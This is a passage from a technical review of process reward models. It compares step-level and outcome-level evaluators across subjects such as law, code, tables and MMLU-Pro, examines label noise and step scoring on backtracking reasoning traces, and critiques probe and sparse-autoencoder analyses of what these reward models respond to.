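Zeng and colleagues then trained their own PRM, VersaPRM, on other MMLU-Pro questions from the same 14 categories. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated 84,098 solutions, and the larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which was given the correct answers, marked the first bad step in each. In law, VersaPRM beat majority voting by 7.9 points, compared with 1.3 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM. (This comparison probably used more solutions per question than the table did.) The result shows that training on a subject helps with new questions in that subject, but not that a PRM can handle subjects it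 wasn't trained on.

Chen, Wang and colleagues reported more encouraging results on transfer in *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code* (AAAI 2026). They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B as a step scorer twice, once on mathematical solutions and once on programming solutions, and used each PRM to choose among programs that a policy had written. Averaged over four benchmarks and three policies, a single program was right 58.8% of the time and a majority vote 60.8%. The PRM trained on code reached 62.6% and the one trained on mathematics 63.6%. The mathematical PRM did better than the code PRM in eight of the 12 comparisons and worse in two.

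Programming is much closer to mathematics than law is, and Qwen2.5-72B had learned a lot about code before its PRM training. The comparison also depends on how good the code-trained PRM was. The mathematical labels were filtered to keep only steps where several models agreed about the error. A language model labelled the code data, apparently without that filter, so poorer labels may have weakened the code-trained PRM.

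Chen and colleagues also looked for what the PRMs respond to in both mathematics and code. They ran each solution through a reference model and multiplied every weight by its gradient, which measures how much a small change in that weight would alter the output. The resulting numbers describe how the solution activates the model. By this measure, the solutions that the PRMs had selected in mathematics and code were more alike (30.95) than solutions in general (26.75). Chen and colleagues conclude that PRMs give higher scores to familiar patterns of reasoning, such as rethinking an earlier step, whatever the subject.

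If that is right, a PRM could transfer well only if good reasoning in the new subject looks like good reasoning in the old one. Another possible explanation is that correct solutions resemble one another more than incorrect ones do, and the PRMs selected more correct ones. Comparing the selected solutions with randomly chosen correct solutions would distinguish between these explanations.

### Accurate step verdicts, poor selection

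A PRM can also lose its advantage on a new dataset for the same task. Tang, Zhou and Mesgar (2025), in *Exploring Generative Process Reward Modeling for Semi-Structured Data*, trained step judges to check answers to questions about tables. Their best judge used GenPRM's method, with both a written analysis and a short program. They trained it on WTQ and TabFact, then tested it on those datasets and on CRT, which has more complex questions, and SciTab, which requires scientific knowledge.

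The judge selected answers better than a majority vote on the familiar datasets but worse on the unfamiliar ones, scoring 53% against the vote's 56% on CRT and 60% against 62% on SciTab.

The judge did better at assessing individual steps. Tang and colleagues labelled 1,916 steps by hand, and the 7-billion-parameter judge correctly classified 91% of those from WTQ, 90% from TabFact, 78% from CRT and 85% from SciTab. Approving every step would have been right 71% of the time across the four datasets, so the CRT result is modest. The SciTab result is respectable, but the judge still did worse than the vote on that dataset.

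Tang and colleagues suggest that the steps in these solutions depend on one another only loosely, so a mistake in one often doesn't affect the answer. Suppose a table lists football matches, and the question is which of two teams won more home games. One solution miscounts a team's wins and gives the wrong answer, but its five other steps correctly describe the table. Another solution has four steps, gets an irrelevant date wrong and gives the right answer. If right steps score 0.95 and wrong steps 0.10, the mean is 0.81 for the solution with the wrong answer and 0.74 for the one with the right answer. The minimum is 0.10 for both.

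Neither rule can distinguish an error that changes the answer from one that doesn't. Step values could, because a policy would usually still succeed after a harmless error. However, Tang and colleagues discarded training examples where the rollout label and a language model's judgement disagreed, which probably removed many of the harmless errors from which the judge could have learned the difference.

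### Judging the steps or the outcome

Comparing step judges with step scorers can't show whether scoring steps is a good idea in the first place. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, compared four evaluators on the 14 MMLU-Pro categories:

- an outcome scorer, which is an ordinary ORM
- a step scorer, whose lowest step score counts as the solution's score
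- an outcome judge, which writes an analysis of the whole solution and then says whether the answer is correct
- a step judge, which gives a verdict on each step, stops at the first error and then says whether the solution is correct.

All four started from the same 14-billion-parameter model, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, and were trained on the solutions in VersaPRM's training set. The judges were trained to imitate only the QwQ-32B rationales whose verdicts matched the labels. At test time, each judge generated ten rationales per solution, and Lee and colleagues averaged the scores.

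A separate test on mathematics with human step labels gave the usual results. The step scorer selected better than the outcome scorer, and both judges selected better than both scorers. The order changed on MMLU-Pro. The next table gives the percentage of questions solved when each evaluator chose among 16 solutions. Perfect selection counts a question as solved if any of the 16 is right.

| Policy | One solution | Majority vote | Outcome scorer | Step scorer | Outcome judge | Step judge | Perfect selection |
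|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 40.4 | 48.4 | 61.1 | 60.3 | 65.3 | 59.7 | 83.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.0 | 62.5 | 68.0 | 68.0 | 70.1 | 67.4 | 84.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.3 | 57.5 | 64.9 | 64.9 | 70.0 | 64.3 | 85.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.4 | 55.0 | 61.9 | 61.3 | 64.6 | 62.2 | 73.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 65.9 | 72.0 | 72.2 | 72.6 | 76.0 | 73.8 | 90.2 |

The outcome judge scored highest with every policy, 2 to 5 points above the next best evaluator. Lee and colleagues call the step judge "not competitive", which is a little harsh, since it averaged 65.5% over the five policies, about the same as the outcome scorer (65.6%) and the step scorer (65.4%). But it took about 60 times as long per solution as either scorer, and the text it generated in that time did not improve accuracy. The outcome judge averaged 69.2% and took over 100 times as long as a scorer.

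The outcome judge also works through the solution step by step, as prompted, but unlike the step judge, it doesn't have to commit to a verdict on each step or stop at the first error. The result is therefore evidence against making every step verdict binding, not against examining the steps.

An outcome judge could also do well by answering the question itself and comparing its answer with the solution's final answer. Lee and colleagues tested a version of this by replacing the intermediate steps with steps from other solutions while keeping the final answers. Both outcome evaluators did much worse, so they weren't relying on the answer alone. The test used mathematics problems, though, and a judge may find it easier to recognise the right option in a multiple-choice question.

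Because the evaluators had trained on all 14 categories, the table doesn't test an unfamiliar subject. Lee and colleagues came closer with three other benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (doctoral-level science), MedQA (medicine) and LEXam (law). The outcome judge did best on GPQA-Diamond. In medicine and law, both judges clearly beat both scorers, and the outcome judge matched or beat the step judge. These results and the smaller tests of ThinkPRM support the claim that writing a rationale helps on unfamiliar material. However, the training data included health and law, so only the exams were new. The medical and legal tests also covered only two policies, because the other three did worse than random guessing on these exams.

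Another experiment suggests why judges might have the advantage. Lee and colleagues trained each evaluator on a single category and tested it on the same one. The scorers did far worse than after training on all 14 categories, while the judges did only slightly worse and sometimes better. The scorers evidently needed more examples than one subject provided, and examples from other subjects helped.

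### Errors that add up

Lee and colleagues offer two explanations for the poor showing of step-based evaluation. One is that errors accumulate over a long solution. If a PRM's user multiplies the step scores, the logarithm of the result is the sum of the logarithms of the step scores, and so the errors in those logarithms add up too. For a solution with T steps, they prove that the total error Δ satisfies

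E[Δ²] ≥ (σ² − 2kρ)T.

Here σ² is the minimum average variance of the error per step, k is how many steps apart two related errors can be, and ρ limits how strongly such errors can cancel out.

If σ = 0.1, each step score is typically off by about 10%, and if the errors are independent, the typical error in the logarithm of the solution's score is 0.1 × √T. With four steps this is 0.2, and a solution that should score 0.30 might get 0.25 or 0.37. With 64 steps it is 0.8, and the same solution might get 0.13 or 0.67. A step judge's score also varies with the rationale it writes, which adds to the variance of each step.

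Lee and colleagues give an upper limit on the error of outcome evaluators that doesn't grow with solution length. This follows directly from their assumption that the variance of that error doesn't depend on length, but a long solution is probably harder for any evaluator to judge. They also define the step scorer's result as a product in the proof but use the minimum in the experiments.

Using the minimum step score has a different problem with length, because each extra step is another chance for a false alarm. If a correct step has a 3% chance of getting a very low score, this happens at least once in 14% of flawless five-step solutions and 46% of flawless 20-step ones.

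The measurements support the length explanation better for the step judge than for the step scorer. Both lost more accuracy on longer solutions than the outcome evaluators did. Lee and colleagues also compared the average solution length in each of the 14 categories with each evaluator's improvement over majority voting. The correlation was −0.61 for the step judge but −0.06 for the step scorer, which is no evidence of a relationship.

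### Noisy labels and missing long solutions

The other explanation is errors in the step labels. Zeng and colleagues checked 90 of VersaPRM's training solutions by hand. They agreed with the label for 83% of the solutions marked error-free and 70% of those marked flawed, which implies that about a quarter of the labels are wrong. When they withheld the correct answer and the detailed criteria from the labelling model, agreement on solutions marked error-free fell to 7%. Outcome labels avoid this problem because they come straight from the answer key.

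Lee and colleagues tested the effect of such noise by randomly flipping some of the human labels in PRM800K. The step scorer became much less accurate, but the step judge was fairly robust, so noise alone can't explain why the step judge did poorly on MMLU-Pro.

They attribute this to how its training data was filtered. The filter kept a rationale only if it agreed with the label on every step up to the first error, which is less likely for long solutions. If the two agree on 95% of steps, a four-step solution passes 81% of the time and a 30-step solution 21% of the time. The filter kept 28% of solutions for the step judge, compared with 51% for the outcome judge. In engineering, where the problem was worst, it kept under 14%. The step judge was therefore trained on few long solutions but tested on many.

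Lee and colleagues tried to fix this, and the results suggest that neither explanation is complete. A looser filter kept 45.5% of the solutions and brought their lengths about a third closer to those in the test set. But the step judge's accuracy on Llama-3.1-8B's solutions rose only from 64.3% to 64.8%, still below the outcome judge's 70.0%. Revising the labels with a newer model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, improved the step judge by about the same amount and the step scorer by 1 point. The revised labels may have been noisy too.

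The outcome judge's training may be a simpler explanation for part of the gap. It was trained to do what the test measures, which is to pick the right answer, and its labels were exact. It also had nearly twice as many training rationales as the step judge (171,780 against 94,156).

### Training on what subjects have in common

A developer could try to teach a PRM a skill that applies to all subjects instead of adding data from more of them. *ContextPRM* (2025) describes a step scorer that is trained to judge whether each step follows from the one before. Its input is only the question, the previous step and the current step. For step 4 of the fraction problem, the input would include 5x = 2(3x − 7) followed by 5x = 6x − 7, which is enough to catch the error. The scorer would miss a contradiction with any step before the previous one.

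The researchers reused VersaPRM's training solutions but had GPT-4o-mini relabel them for factual errors, misreadings of the question, faulty logic and irrelevant steps. The new labels put the first error earlier in 43% of the solutions and marked errors in a quarter of the solutions that the old labels had marked error-free. The new labels are clearly stricter, but showing that they are more accurate would require comparing them with human judgements.

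In the nine categories furthest from mathematics, the new PRM improved on majority voting by 6.5 points, compared with 2.2 for VersaPRM and about 0.5 for mathematical PRMs. The comparison with VersaPRM is well controlled because both started from the same model and used the same solutions. Restricting the input alone improved on VersaPRM by 1.1 points and changing the labels alone by 0.8, but doing both improved on it by 4.3. Accuracy in mathematics fell by 2.2 points.

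It is less clear that ContextPRM learned coherence rather than facts. One of the paper's example solutions includes the false claim that beta-oxidation, the breakdown of fatty acids, requires biotin. The correct answer is riboflavin, but nothing in the previous step contradicts the claim. ContextPRM gave it a score of 0.01, while VersaPRM gave it 0.98. Spotting this error takes knowledge of biochemistry, which ContextPRM must have got from its base model or its training labels.

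The labels also conflict with the stated aim in one respect, because every step after the first error counts as wrong. In the fraction problem, x = 7 follows from 5x = 6x − 7, but a PRM that sees only those two lines and the question would have to learn to reject this valid inference.

The study's best test of transfer was to train on one category and test on all of them. Training only on psychology improved on majority voting by an average of 3.6 points, philosophy by 3.4, physics by 1.7 and history by 1.2. The researchers conclude that subjects that depend more on logic than on facts give better training data. The history result is weak evidence for this, since its training set had only 81 questions, compared with 498 for psychology. Philosophy and physics are stronger evidence, because philosophy led to a larger improvement with 199 questions than physics did with 500.

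*Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* instead prioritises certainty in the labels. Its training set, FoVER-40K, combines logic problems checked with Z3 and formal proofs checked with Isabelle, another program for verifying proofs. PRMs trained on it also got better at judging reasoning in ordinary language. Such training may teach a PRM to notice invalid inferences in any subject, but it can't supply the facts needed to recognise a false claim about biotin.

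*VeriBound* (2026) aims to put a mathematical limit on the errors of PRMs trained in this way. It draws on PAC-Bayesian theory, which limits how much worse a model can do on new examples than on its training data. A standard bound of this type holds with probability 1 − δ:

expected error ≤ training error + √[(KL + ln(2√m/δ)) / 2m],

where m is the number of training examples and KL measures how far training moved the model from its starting point. With 40,000 labelled steps, a KL of 5,000 and δ = 0.05, the second term is 0.25. A PRM with a training error of 5% could then have an expected error of up to 30%.

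The standard bound assumes that the examples are independent, but steps from the same solution are not. It also applies only to new examples from the same source as the training data. VeriBound aims to cover unfamiliar data. It assumes a bounded loss and training tasks that formal tools can check, but it defines the error on a separate set of test tasks, with labels that may come from people or stronger models. Any guarantee of this kind needs an assumption about how much the test tasks differ from the training tasks, and formal problems alone aren't enough to estimate that difference for a task such as judging a legal argument.

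### Other writers and harder problems

Lee and colleagues trained their evaluators only on solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, so the other four rows of their table show how well the evaluators judge solutions from other models. We can compare the rows by how much of the gap between one solution and perfect selection each evaluator closed. The step scorer closed 41% of the gap for Llama-3.1-8B, 46% for SmolLM3-3B, 41% for Qwen2.5-7B and 43% for Gemma-2-9B, but only 28% for the much stronger Llama-3.1-70B. The outcome judge's share was also lowest for Llama-3.1-70B, at 42%, compared with 48 to 59% for the other models.

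PRMs therefore seem to have little trouble with solutions from an unfamiliar model of similar ability, but more trouble with those from a more capable one. The mathematical PRM in Chen and colleagues' study shows a similar trend. Its advantage over majority voting was 4.7 points with a 7-billion-parameter policy, 2.4 with a 32-billion-parameter one and 1.1 with QwQ-32B, a thinking model. A stronger policy's remaining mistakes are likely to be on harder problems and to look more convincing. This matters to anyone using a small PRM to supervise a larger model.

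Harder problems also seem to widen the gap between step-based and outcome-based evaluation. Lee and colleagues had their mathematical evaluators predict whether ProcessBench solutions reached the right answer. On the Olympiad-level problems, the outcome judge's lead over the step judge grew, and with 7-billion-parameter models, the step scorer also fell slightly behind the outcome scorer. This test puts step evaluators at a disadvantage because many Olympiad-level solutions reach the right answer despite a wrong step, and a PRM that correctly rejects such a solution is marked wrong.

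ProcessBench dates from 2024, so its solutions come from models far weaker than today's. The closest thing to a test at the current frontier is Nie and colleagues' set of research-level proofs. They found that gpt-oss-120b was much better at judging stated errors than whole proofs, which suggests that the main difficulty with hard material is finding the error.

### Why the studies disagree

| Evaluator | Trained on | Tested on | Selection rule | Gain over majority vote (points) |
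|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | Mathematics | 13 other MMLU-Pro categories | Weighted vote | +0.7 |
| Mathematical PRM, 72B | Mathematics | Code | Highest score | +2.7 |
| Step judge for tables, 7B | Two table datasets | Two other table datasets | Highest mean score | −3 and −2 |
| Step scorer, 14B | 14 MMLU-Pro categories | The same categories, new questions | Highest score | +7.3 |
| ContextPRM, 8B | 14 MMLU-Pro categories | Nine of the same categories, new questions | Weighted vote | +6.5 |

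Some of the disagreement arises because the studies tested different things. Only the first two rows cover fields absent from the PRM's training, and code is the closer of the two to mathematics. The two largest gains come from studies that trained on the subjects they tested.

The first and third rows are hard to compare because they use different selection rules. With Llama-3.1-8B's solutions, a PRM that assigned random scores would still get close to the majority vote's 57% under weighted voting, because random weights tend to even out. If the user picked the highest-scoring solution instead, the same PRM would get about 50%, the accuracy of one random solution. A PRM that gains 0.7 points in a weighted vote may therefore be only slightly better than random scoring. The table judge that scored 3 points below the vote may still have been much better than chance.

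The starting model also matters, possibly as much as the training method. VersaPRM and the step scorer from Lee and colleagues learned from the same solutions and step labels. VersaPRM, built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, gained 2.2 points over majority voting in the nine non-mathematical categories. Lee and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter scorer gained 7.3 points across all 14 categories. The different categories and selection rules explain some of this gap of about 5 points, but it is at least as large as the 4.3 points that ContextPRM's new input and labels added to VersaPRM's gain.

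Label quality probably explains the reversal between mathematics and MMLU-Pro in Lee and colleagues' results better than it explains the differences between studies. Step scorers beat outcome scorers when people had labelled the steps, but not when a language model had. Repeating the MMLU-Pro comparison with expert step labels would show whether the subject or the labels caused the reversal. It would also let researchers measure how well step verdicts transfer to fields such as law and medicine, where existing tests measure only the choice of answer.

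## Step scores on long reasoning that backtracks

Thinking models often write down a wrong guess, notice the mistake and try again before they answer. Most PRMs learned from solutions that run straight from the question to the answer, and many of their labels follow the rule that a mistake spoils every step after it. That rule fails when a later step takes the mistake back. Suppose a thinking model works on the fraction problem like this:

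1. The denominator is 3x − 7, so 5x = 2(3x − 7).
2. That gives 5x = 6x − 7, so x = 7.
3. Check: 7/(21 − 7) = 7/14 = 1/2, not 2/5, so 7 is wrong.
4. The 2 also multiplies the 7, so the line should be 5x = 6x − 14.
5. So x = 14. Check: 14/(42 − 7) = 14/35 = 2/5.

The table applies three definitions of a good step to this trace. The last column gives plausible step values for a policy that usually checks its work.

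| Step | Correct in itself? | Everything so far correct? | Chance of reaching 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | 0.90 |
| 2 | No | No | 0.60 |
| 3 | Yes | No | 0.80 |
| 4 | Yes | No | 0.98 |
| 5 | Yes | No | 1.00 |

If each step is judged on its own, only step 2 is bad. If each prefix is judged, meaning the solution up to and including a given step, everything from step 2 onwards is bad, even the final check. If the steps are judged by eventual success, step 2 is a setback that steps 3 and 4 repair.

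The usual ways of combining step scores work poorly on traces that backtrack. If right steps score 0.95 and wrong ones 0.10, the minimum for this trace is 0.10, the same as for the original flawed solution, which answered 7. A trace with a hundred steps will probably contain a wrong one, so taking the minimum would give most long traces a low score whether or not the final answer is right. Using only the last step's score avoids this problem but doesn't show where the mistake was.

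Guided search has a different problem. After step 2, the search might have to choose between a candidate that checks the 7 and one that gives 7 as the answer. A PRM that has learned the prefix definition should score both low, because both follow a mistake, so its scores can't help the search choose the check.

### Training on the weakest link

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* turns the prefix definition into a training method that needs only final answers. Its principle is that a solution is right if every step is right and wrong if any step is wrong. The PRM outputs, for each prefix, the probability pₜ that it contains an error. The method then combines these into one probability for the whole solution,

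p̂ = Σ wₜpₜ, with wₜ = exp(pₜ/α) / Σⱼ exp(pⱼ/α),

and trains the PRM so that p̂ matches whether the final answer was wrong. The weights favour the prefixes that look most faulty, and α controls how strongly. If five prefixes have error probabilities of 0.02, 0.05, 0.05, 0.90 and 0.90, then p̂ is 0.88 with α = 0.2 and 0.57 with α = 1. The plain average is 0.38.

Using the maximum would express the principle more directly, but it failed in early runs. The last prefix is enough to predict whether the answer is wrong, so the PRM learned to give error probabilities near zero until the final step. It had effectively become an ORM. The weighted sum gives every prefix some influence on the result.

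With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the Math-Shepherd solutions, the method scored 40.2 on ProcessBench, while a PRM trained on that dataset's rollout labels scored 27.8. PRMs trained on human step labels still do better. On 8,360 solutions from MMLU-Pro, a 4-billion-parameter version scored 46.0 without step labels and 49.5 with them. For that test, a training solution counted as wrong if any step was wrong, even if its final answer was right.

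A trace that corrects itself breaks the method's assumption. The trace above ends in 14, so its training label would imply that no prefix contains an error, even the one ending with x = 7. The researchers tested a similar mismatch by replacing up to 20% of the correct training solutions with flawed ones still marked as correct. The ProcessBench score fell only from 64.3 to 62.0. Thinking models could produce a much larger share of such cases, since they often retract a guess before reaching the right answer.

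### Judging only the claims that still stand

An appendix to the same paper proposes handling retraction by representing the reasoning at each moment as a graph. Each premise, intermediate result or answer is a node, and an arrow runs from one node to another if the second follows from the first. A step can add, change or delete nodes. The graph contains an error if any remaining node is false or doesn't follow from the nodes that point to it.

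| After step | Claims still standing | Error present? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5x = 2(3x − 7) | No |
| 2 | 5x = 2(3x − 7), 5x = 6x − 7, x = 7 | Yes |
| 3 | 5x = 2(3x − 7), 5x = 6x − 7 | Yes |
| 4 | 5x = 2(3x − 7), 5x = 6x − 14 | No |
| 5 | 5x = 2(3x − 7), 5x = 6x − 14, x = 14 | No |

The weakest-link principle still holds when steps only add claims, because adding claims can't fix a faulty graph, but deleting one can. The proposed method scores a step by writing out the surviving claims as an ordinary solution, using the PRM to estimate the probability of an error, and comparing this with the estimate for the previous graph. Step 2 raises the probability, so it counts as harmful, while step 4 lowers it and counts as helpful.

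This is the most coherent definition of correctness for reasoning that backtracks, but it is untested on such reasoning because all the paper's experiments use linear solutions. The definition also undervalues checking. The correction depends on step 3, which shows that x = 7 is wrong. But step 3 counts as neutral because it removes only that claim and leaves the faulty line that produced it, so the graph still contains an error.

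Building the graph would also be hard. Some model has to identify which claims a step withdraws, and a thinking model may drop an approach by writing "Alternatively" without labelling it wrong. Scoring could also take a lot of compute. An ordinary step scorer handles a whole solution in one pass, but here the text to be scored can change after every step, so a trace of 150 steps could need 150 passes.

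### How often a second look changes the answer

The problem would matter less if thinking models seldom corrected themselves. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined 3,427 traces from each of eight thinking models on five mathematics benchmarks. They used a language model to locate every candidate answer in each trace, and people judged 94% of a sample of these extractions correct. They define a reflection as the text between one candidate answer and the next.

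More than 90% of reflections confirmed the previous answer. For most models, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one, as steps 3 to 5 do in the fraction example. The text after the first candidate answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

Kang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on traces cut off after one to six candidate answers. With the same number of tokens, training on the longest traces gave accuracy 4.05 points higher than training on the shortest. Better first answers contributed 3.75 of those points, and better correction the other 0.3.

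Their definition leaves out much of what people mean by backtracking. If the model had corrected the slip in the bracket before writing x = 7, there would have been no earlier candidate answer, so the correction wouldn't have counted. The study therefore shows that thinking models rarely overturn a finished answer, but not how often they repair mistakes before reaching one.

Repeated confirmation is itself a problem for PRMs because it can inflate an average. The original flawed solution had a mean step score of 0.72. If the model had then restated its wrong answer in five more steps that each scored 0.90, the mean would have risen to 0.81.

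Human annotators found a similar pattern in DeltaBench, a benchmark of long traces from *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li et al., 2025). On average, they judged 67.8% of the reflections useless and 27% of the reasoning redundant. These figures are probably higher than they would be for typical traces, because the researchers selected traces that were likely to contain errors.

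Planting a mistake tests recovery more directly. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) took a model's own correct write-up of a competition problem, removed the sentences that announced the answer, and gave the rest back to the model as the opening of a new trace. They either left this opening unchanged or altered the answer by 1 or 10 wherever it still appeared. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model answered 94.8% of problems correctly with the unchanged opening and 28.5% with the altered one. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 71.4% and 37.0%.

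The test is somewhat artificial, since a model that appears to have nearly finished has less reason to check its work. Liao and colleagues therefore also collected 53 problems with openings that a model had written and that led two smaller models to wrong answers. Most models lost between 3.7 and 11.4 points compared with starting from scratch, but the largest, Qwen3-235B, lost nothing. An early mistake is still a good predictor of failure for small thinking models, but it becomes a less useful signal for a PRM as models get better at recovering.

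### Choosing the next step for a thinking model

In *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) used an existing PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, to guide three thinking models and four standard mathematical models. At each step, the model wrote five candidate continuations, each ending at a blank line, and continued from the one the PRM scored highest. The table compares the accuracy of one unguided solution with that of the guided solution, in percent.

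| Policy | MATH500 | OlympiadBench | MinervaMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Standard models** | | | |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 66 → 68.8 | 30 → 36.4 | 24 → 25.1 |
| Mathstral-7B | 40 → 54.6 | 17 → 24.6 | 11 → 16.2 |
| NuminaMath-7B | 43 → 52.2 | 19 → 21.6 | 10 → 14.7 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 36 → 48.0 | 11 → 18.8 | 11 → 19.5 |
| **Thinking models** | | | |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 54 → 49.4 | 24 → 41.5 | 15 → 14.0 |
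| Qwen3-8B | 74 → 72.8 | 51 → 48.4 | 34 → 29.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 72 → 70.0 | 47 → 46.1 | 15 → 14.3 |

Guidance helped the standard models in all 12 comparisons, with relative gains of 70% or more for the weakest. It lowered the thinking models' accuracy in eight of nine comparisons, and Dontsov and colleagues put the largest relative loss at 14%. In the ninth, guidance raised the DeepSeek thinking model's accuracy on OlympiadBench from 24% to 41.5%, a relative gain of more than 70%. The paper doesn't explain this gain, which doesn't fit its statement that guidance consistently fails to help such models.

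Part of the contrast comes from how much room each model had to improve. When Qwen3-8B made four attempts at each MATH500 problem, at least one was correct for 75% of problems, only one percentage point above its accuracy with a single attempt, so even a perfect selector would have gained little. For the DeepSeek thinking model, four attempts raised the share of problems with a correct answer from 54% to 65%. Good guidance could therefore have helped it, but the PRM made its results worse.

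The thinking models' starting scores look low. Qwen3-8B scored 74% on MATH500 in Dontsov and colleagues' tests, while Kang and colleagues describe MATH500 as an easy benchmark on which the best models exceed 95%. One possible cause is that a length limit cut off some traces before they reached an answer, but Dontsov and colleagues don't state what limit they used. If they used a tight limit, guidance that lengthened the traces would have lowered accuracy even if every chosen step was sound.

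Length may also have affected the PRM's scores directly. Liao and colleagues point out that most open PRMs have context windows of around 4,000 tokens, while thinking models can generate 32,000. A PRM could give poor scores to text longer than it was trained to handle, whatever the style.

The way the experiment divides the text is another likely cause. Splitting at blank lines produces the 150 or more tiny steps that Xiong and colleagues described. Many are fragments such as "Let me check that again", which can hardly be right or wrong, but the PRM still selects one of five such fragments each time. If each choice had a 0.1% chance of sending the trace off course, there would be a 14% chance of this happening at least once in 150 choices.

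The same PRM does less damage when it is used for only one decision per trace. Liao and colleagues had four thinking models begin 64 traces for each problem, stopped each trace after 512 tokens, and used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B to pick the 16 best openings. The models finished only those 16 traces, and a majority vote chose the answer. This used less than 30% of the tokens needed to finish all 64 traces, and average accuracy across four benchmarks changed by between −0.1 and +1.1 points.

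This is weak evidence that the PRM's scores identified good openings. A vote among 16 traces chosen at random might do nearly as well as a vote among 64, and the main results don't include that comparison. Replacing the PRM with a larger one, or with an ORM, also made little difference, as we would expect if the choice of openings hardly mattered.

### Predicting the reward from early layers

Dontsov and colleagues attribute their result to the PRM responding to the style of thinking models' text instead of the mathematics in it. They looked for evidence in the PRM's activations, the numbers the network computes for each token at each of its 28 layers. Early layers mostly have information about the words themselves, while later layers can draw on more processing.

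A linear probe tests what information a layer contains by using a weighted sum of its activations to make a prediction. Here, the researchers fit the weights to predict the PRM's final score for the step. If the probe predicts the score well on steps it wasn't fitted to, the layer already contained information about the score in an easily readable form.

The measure of success is

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²,

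where yᵢ is the score of step i, ŷᵢ is the probe's prediction and ȳ is the average score. A perfect probe gets 1, and one that always predicts the average gets 0. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.30, an R² of 0.6 reduces the typical error to about 0.19.

Dontsov and colleagues fitted probes at every layer, using 12,000 steps from each policy. For steps from the standard models, R² was near zero in the early layers and peaked only in the second half of the network. For steps from the thinking models, it was above 0.6 from the second layer onward. They conclude that the PRM scores thinking models' text by shallow pattern matching.

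The large difference could come from the text itself. Suppose thinking traces mix equations, which the PRM scores around 0.9, with filler such as "Hmm, let me think", which it scores around 0.5. A probe at the second layer could then predict most of the variation in the scores by telling the two apart from their wording, even if the PRM checks each equation carefully in its later layers. Standard solutions contain little filler, so an early probe would have no such easy cue. Fitting the probes only to steps that contain an equation would help to show whether filler explains the difference.

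### Features that prefer thinking models' text

A probe shows that information is present but not which patterns carry it. Single activations are hard to interpret because a network represents more concepts than it has activations, so each concept is spread over many of them. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network meant to separate these concepts. It converts the activations for a token into a much longer list of numbers, called features, nearly all of which are zero, and then reconstructs the activations from that list. Because only a few features are active at once, each tends to respond to a recognisable pattern, which researchers identify by reading the passages that activate the feature most.

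Dontsov and colleagues trained one autoencoder per layer on 800 million tokens, with 32,768 features of which about 60 could be active per token. They then looked at layer 15 for features that prefer thinking models' text, using the score

a_thinking / (a_thinking + a_standard),

where a is the feature's average activation per token on each kind of text. A feature that averages 0.08 on thinking traces and 0.02 on standard solutions scores 0.8. The researchers compared the two kinds of text in 108 pairings of models and datasets. They kept features that scored above 0.7 in at least 80% of 72 pairings and confirmed them on the other 36.

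Of the 50 features that passed, ten respond to mathematical content, such as equations, terms like "remainder" and "slope", or the way mathematical arguments are laid out. The other 40 respond to presentation, such as white space, punctuation and special characters. The researchers conclude from this that the PRM has mainly learned to detect stylistic signatures and that this explains why guidance fails.

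The count doesn't support the conclusion. The selection method picks features that separate two kinds of text, and the most consistent differences between them are stylistic. Even a PRM that scored the mathematics perfectly would have to process line breaks and punctuation, and the same search would find features for them. The 80% figure describes how thinking models' text differs from other text. Learning something about the PRM would require knowing how many of its features track formatting in general, and whether such features are more common in the PRM than in the language model it was built from.

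A feature can also be active without affecting the score. The researchers didn't switch off any of the 50 to see whether the reward changed, so the formatting features may have no effect on it. Dontsov and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment covers only one PRM. Another way to test their explanation would be to rewrite thinking traces in the layout of a standard solution, without altering the mathematics, and run the guidance again to see whether the losses shrink, as they should if style is the cause.

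### Changing the features and watching the score

*Causal Reward Adjustment* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the one behind PRMBench) intervenes on a PRM's features, though not for thinking models, to correct high scores for wrong steps. In the paper's example, a PRM gave 0.973 to a step with the impossible condition 5 ≤ x ≤ −5.

Their explanation is confounding. Suppose annotators tend to approve of steps written in a certain style. The PRM then learns to reward the style as well as the mathematics, and a wrong step in that style gets a high score. The remedy is to ask what the PRM would have scored the step on average if the style had been set independently of the step:

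R_adjusted(x) = Σ_z P(z) R(x, z).

Here R(x, z) is the PRM's score for step x when the researchers set the style feature to level z, and P(z) is how often that level occurs across all steps. Suppose a feature is active in 20% of steps, and a step scores 0.95 with it and 0.60 without it. The adjusted score is 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.60 = 0.67, whether or not the step has that style.

To find the features, the team trained sparse autoencoders on the PRM's activations for more than 190,000 steps. They labelled steps that were mathematically wrong but scored highly, and looked for features whose average activation differed between those steps and all others. They then replaced each selected feature's activation with a range of typical values, rebuilt the PRM's internal state each time, and averaged the resulting scores.

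The next table gives the accuracy of beam search with the original and adjusted scores, averaged over three policies.

| PRM | MATH, original | MATH, adjusted | GSM8K, original | GSM8K, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 55.1 | 58.6 | 76.7 | 78.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 59.5 | 61.9 | 79.2 | 80.5 |

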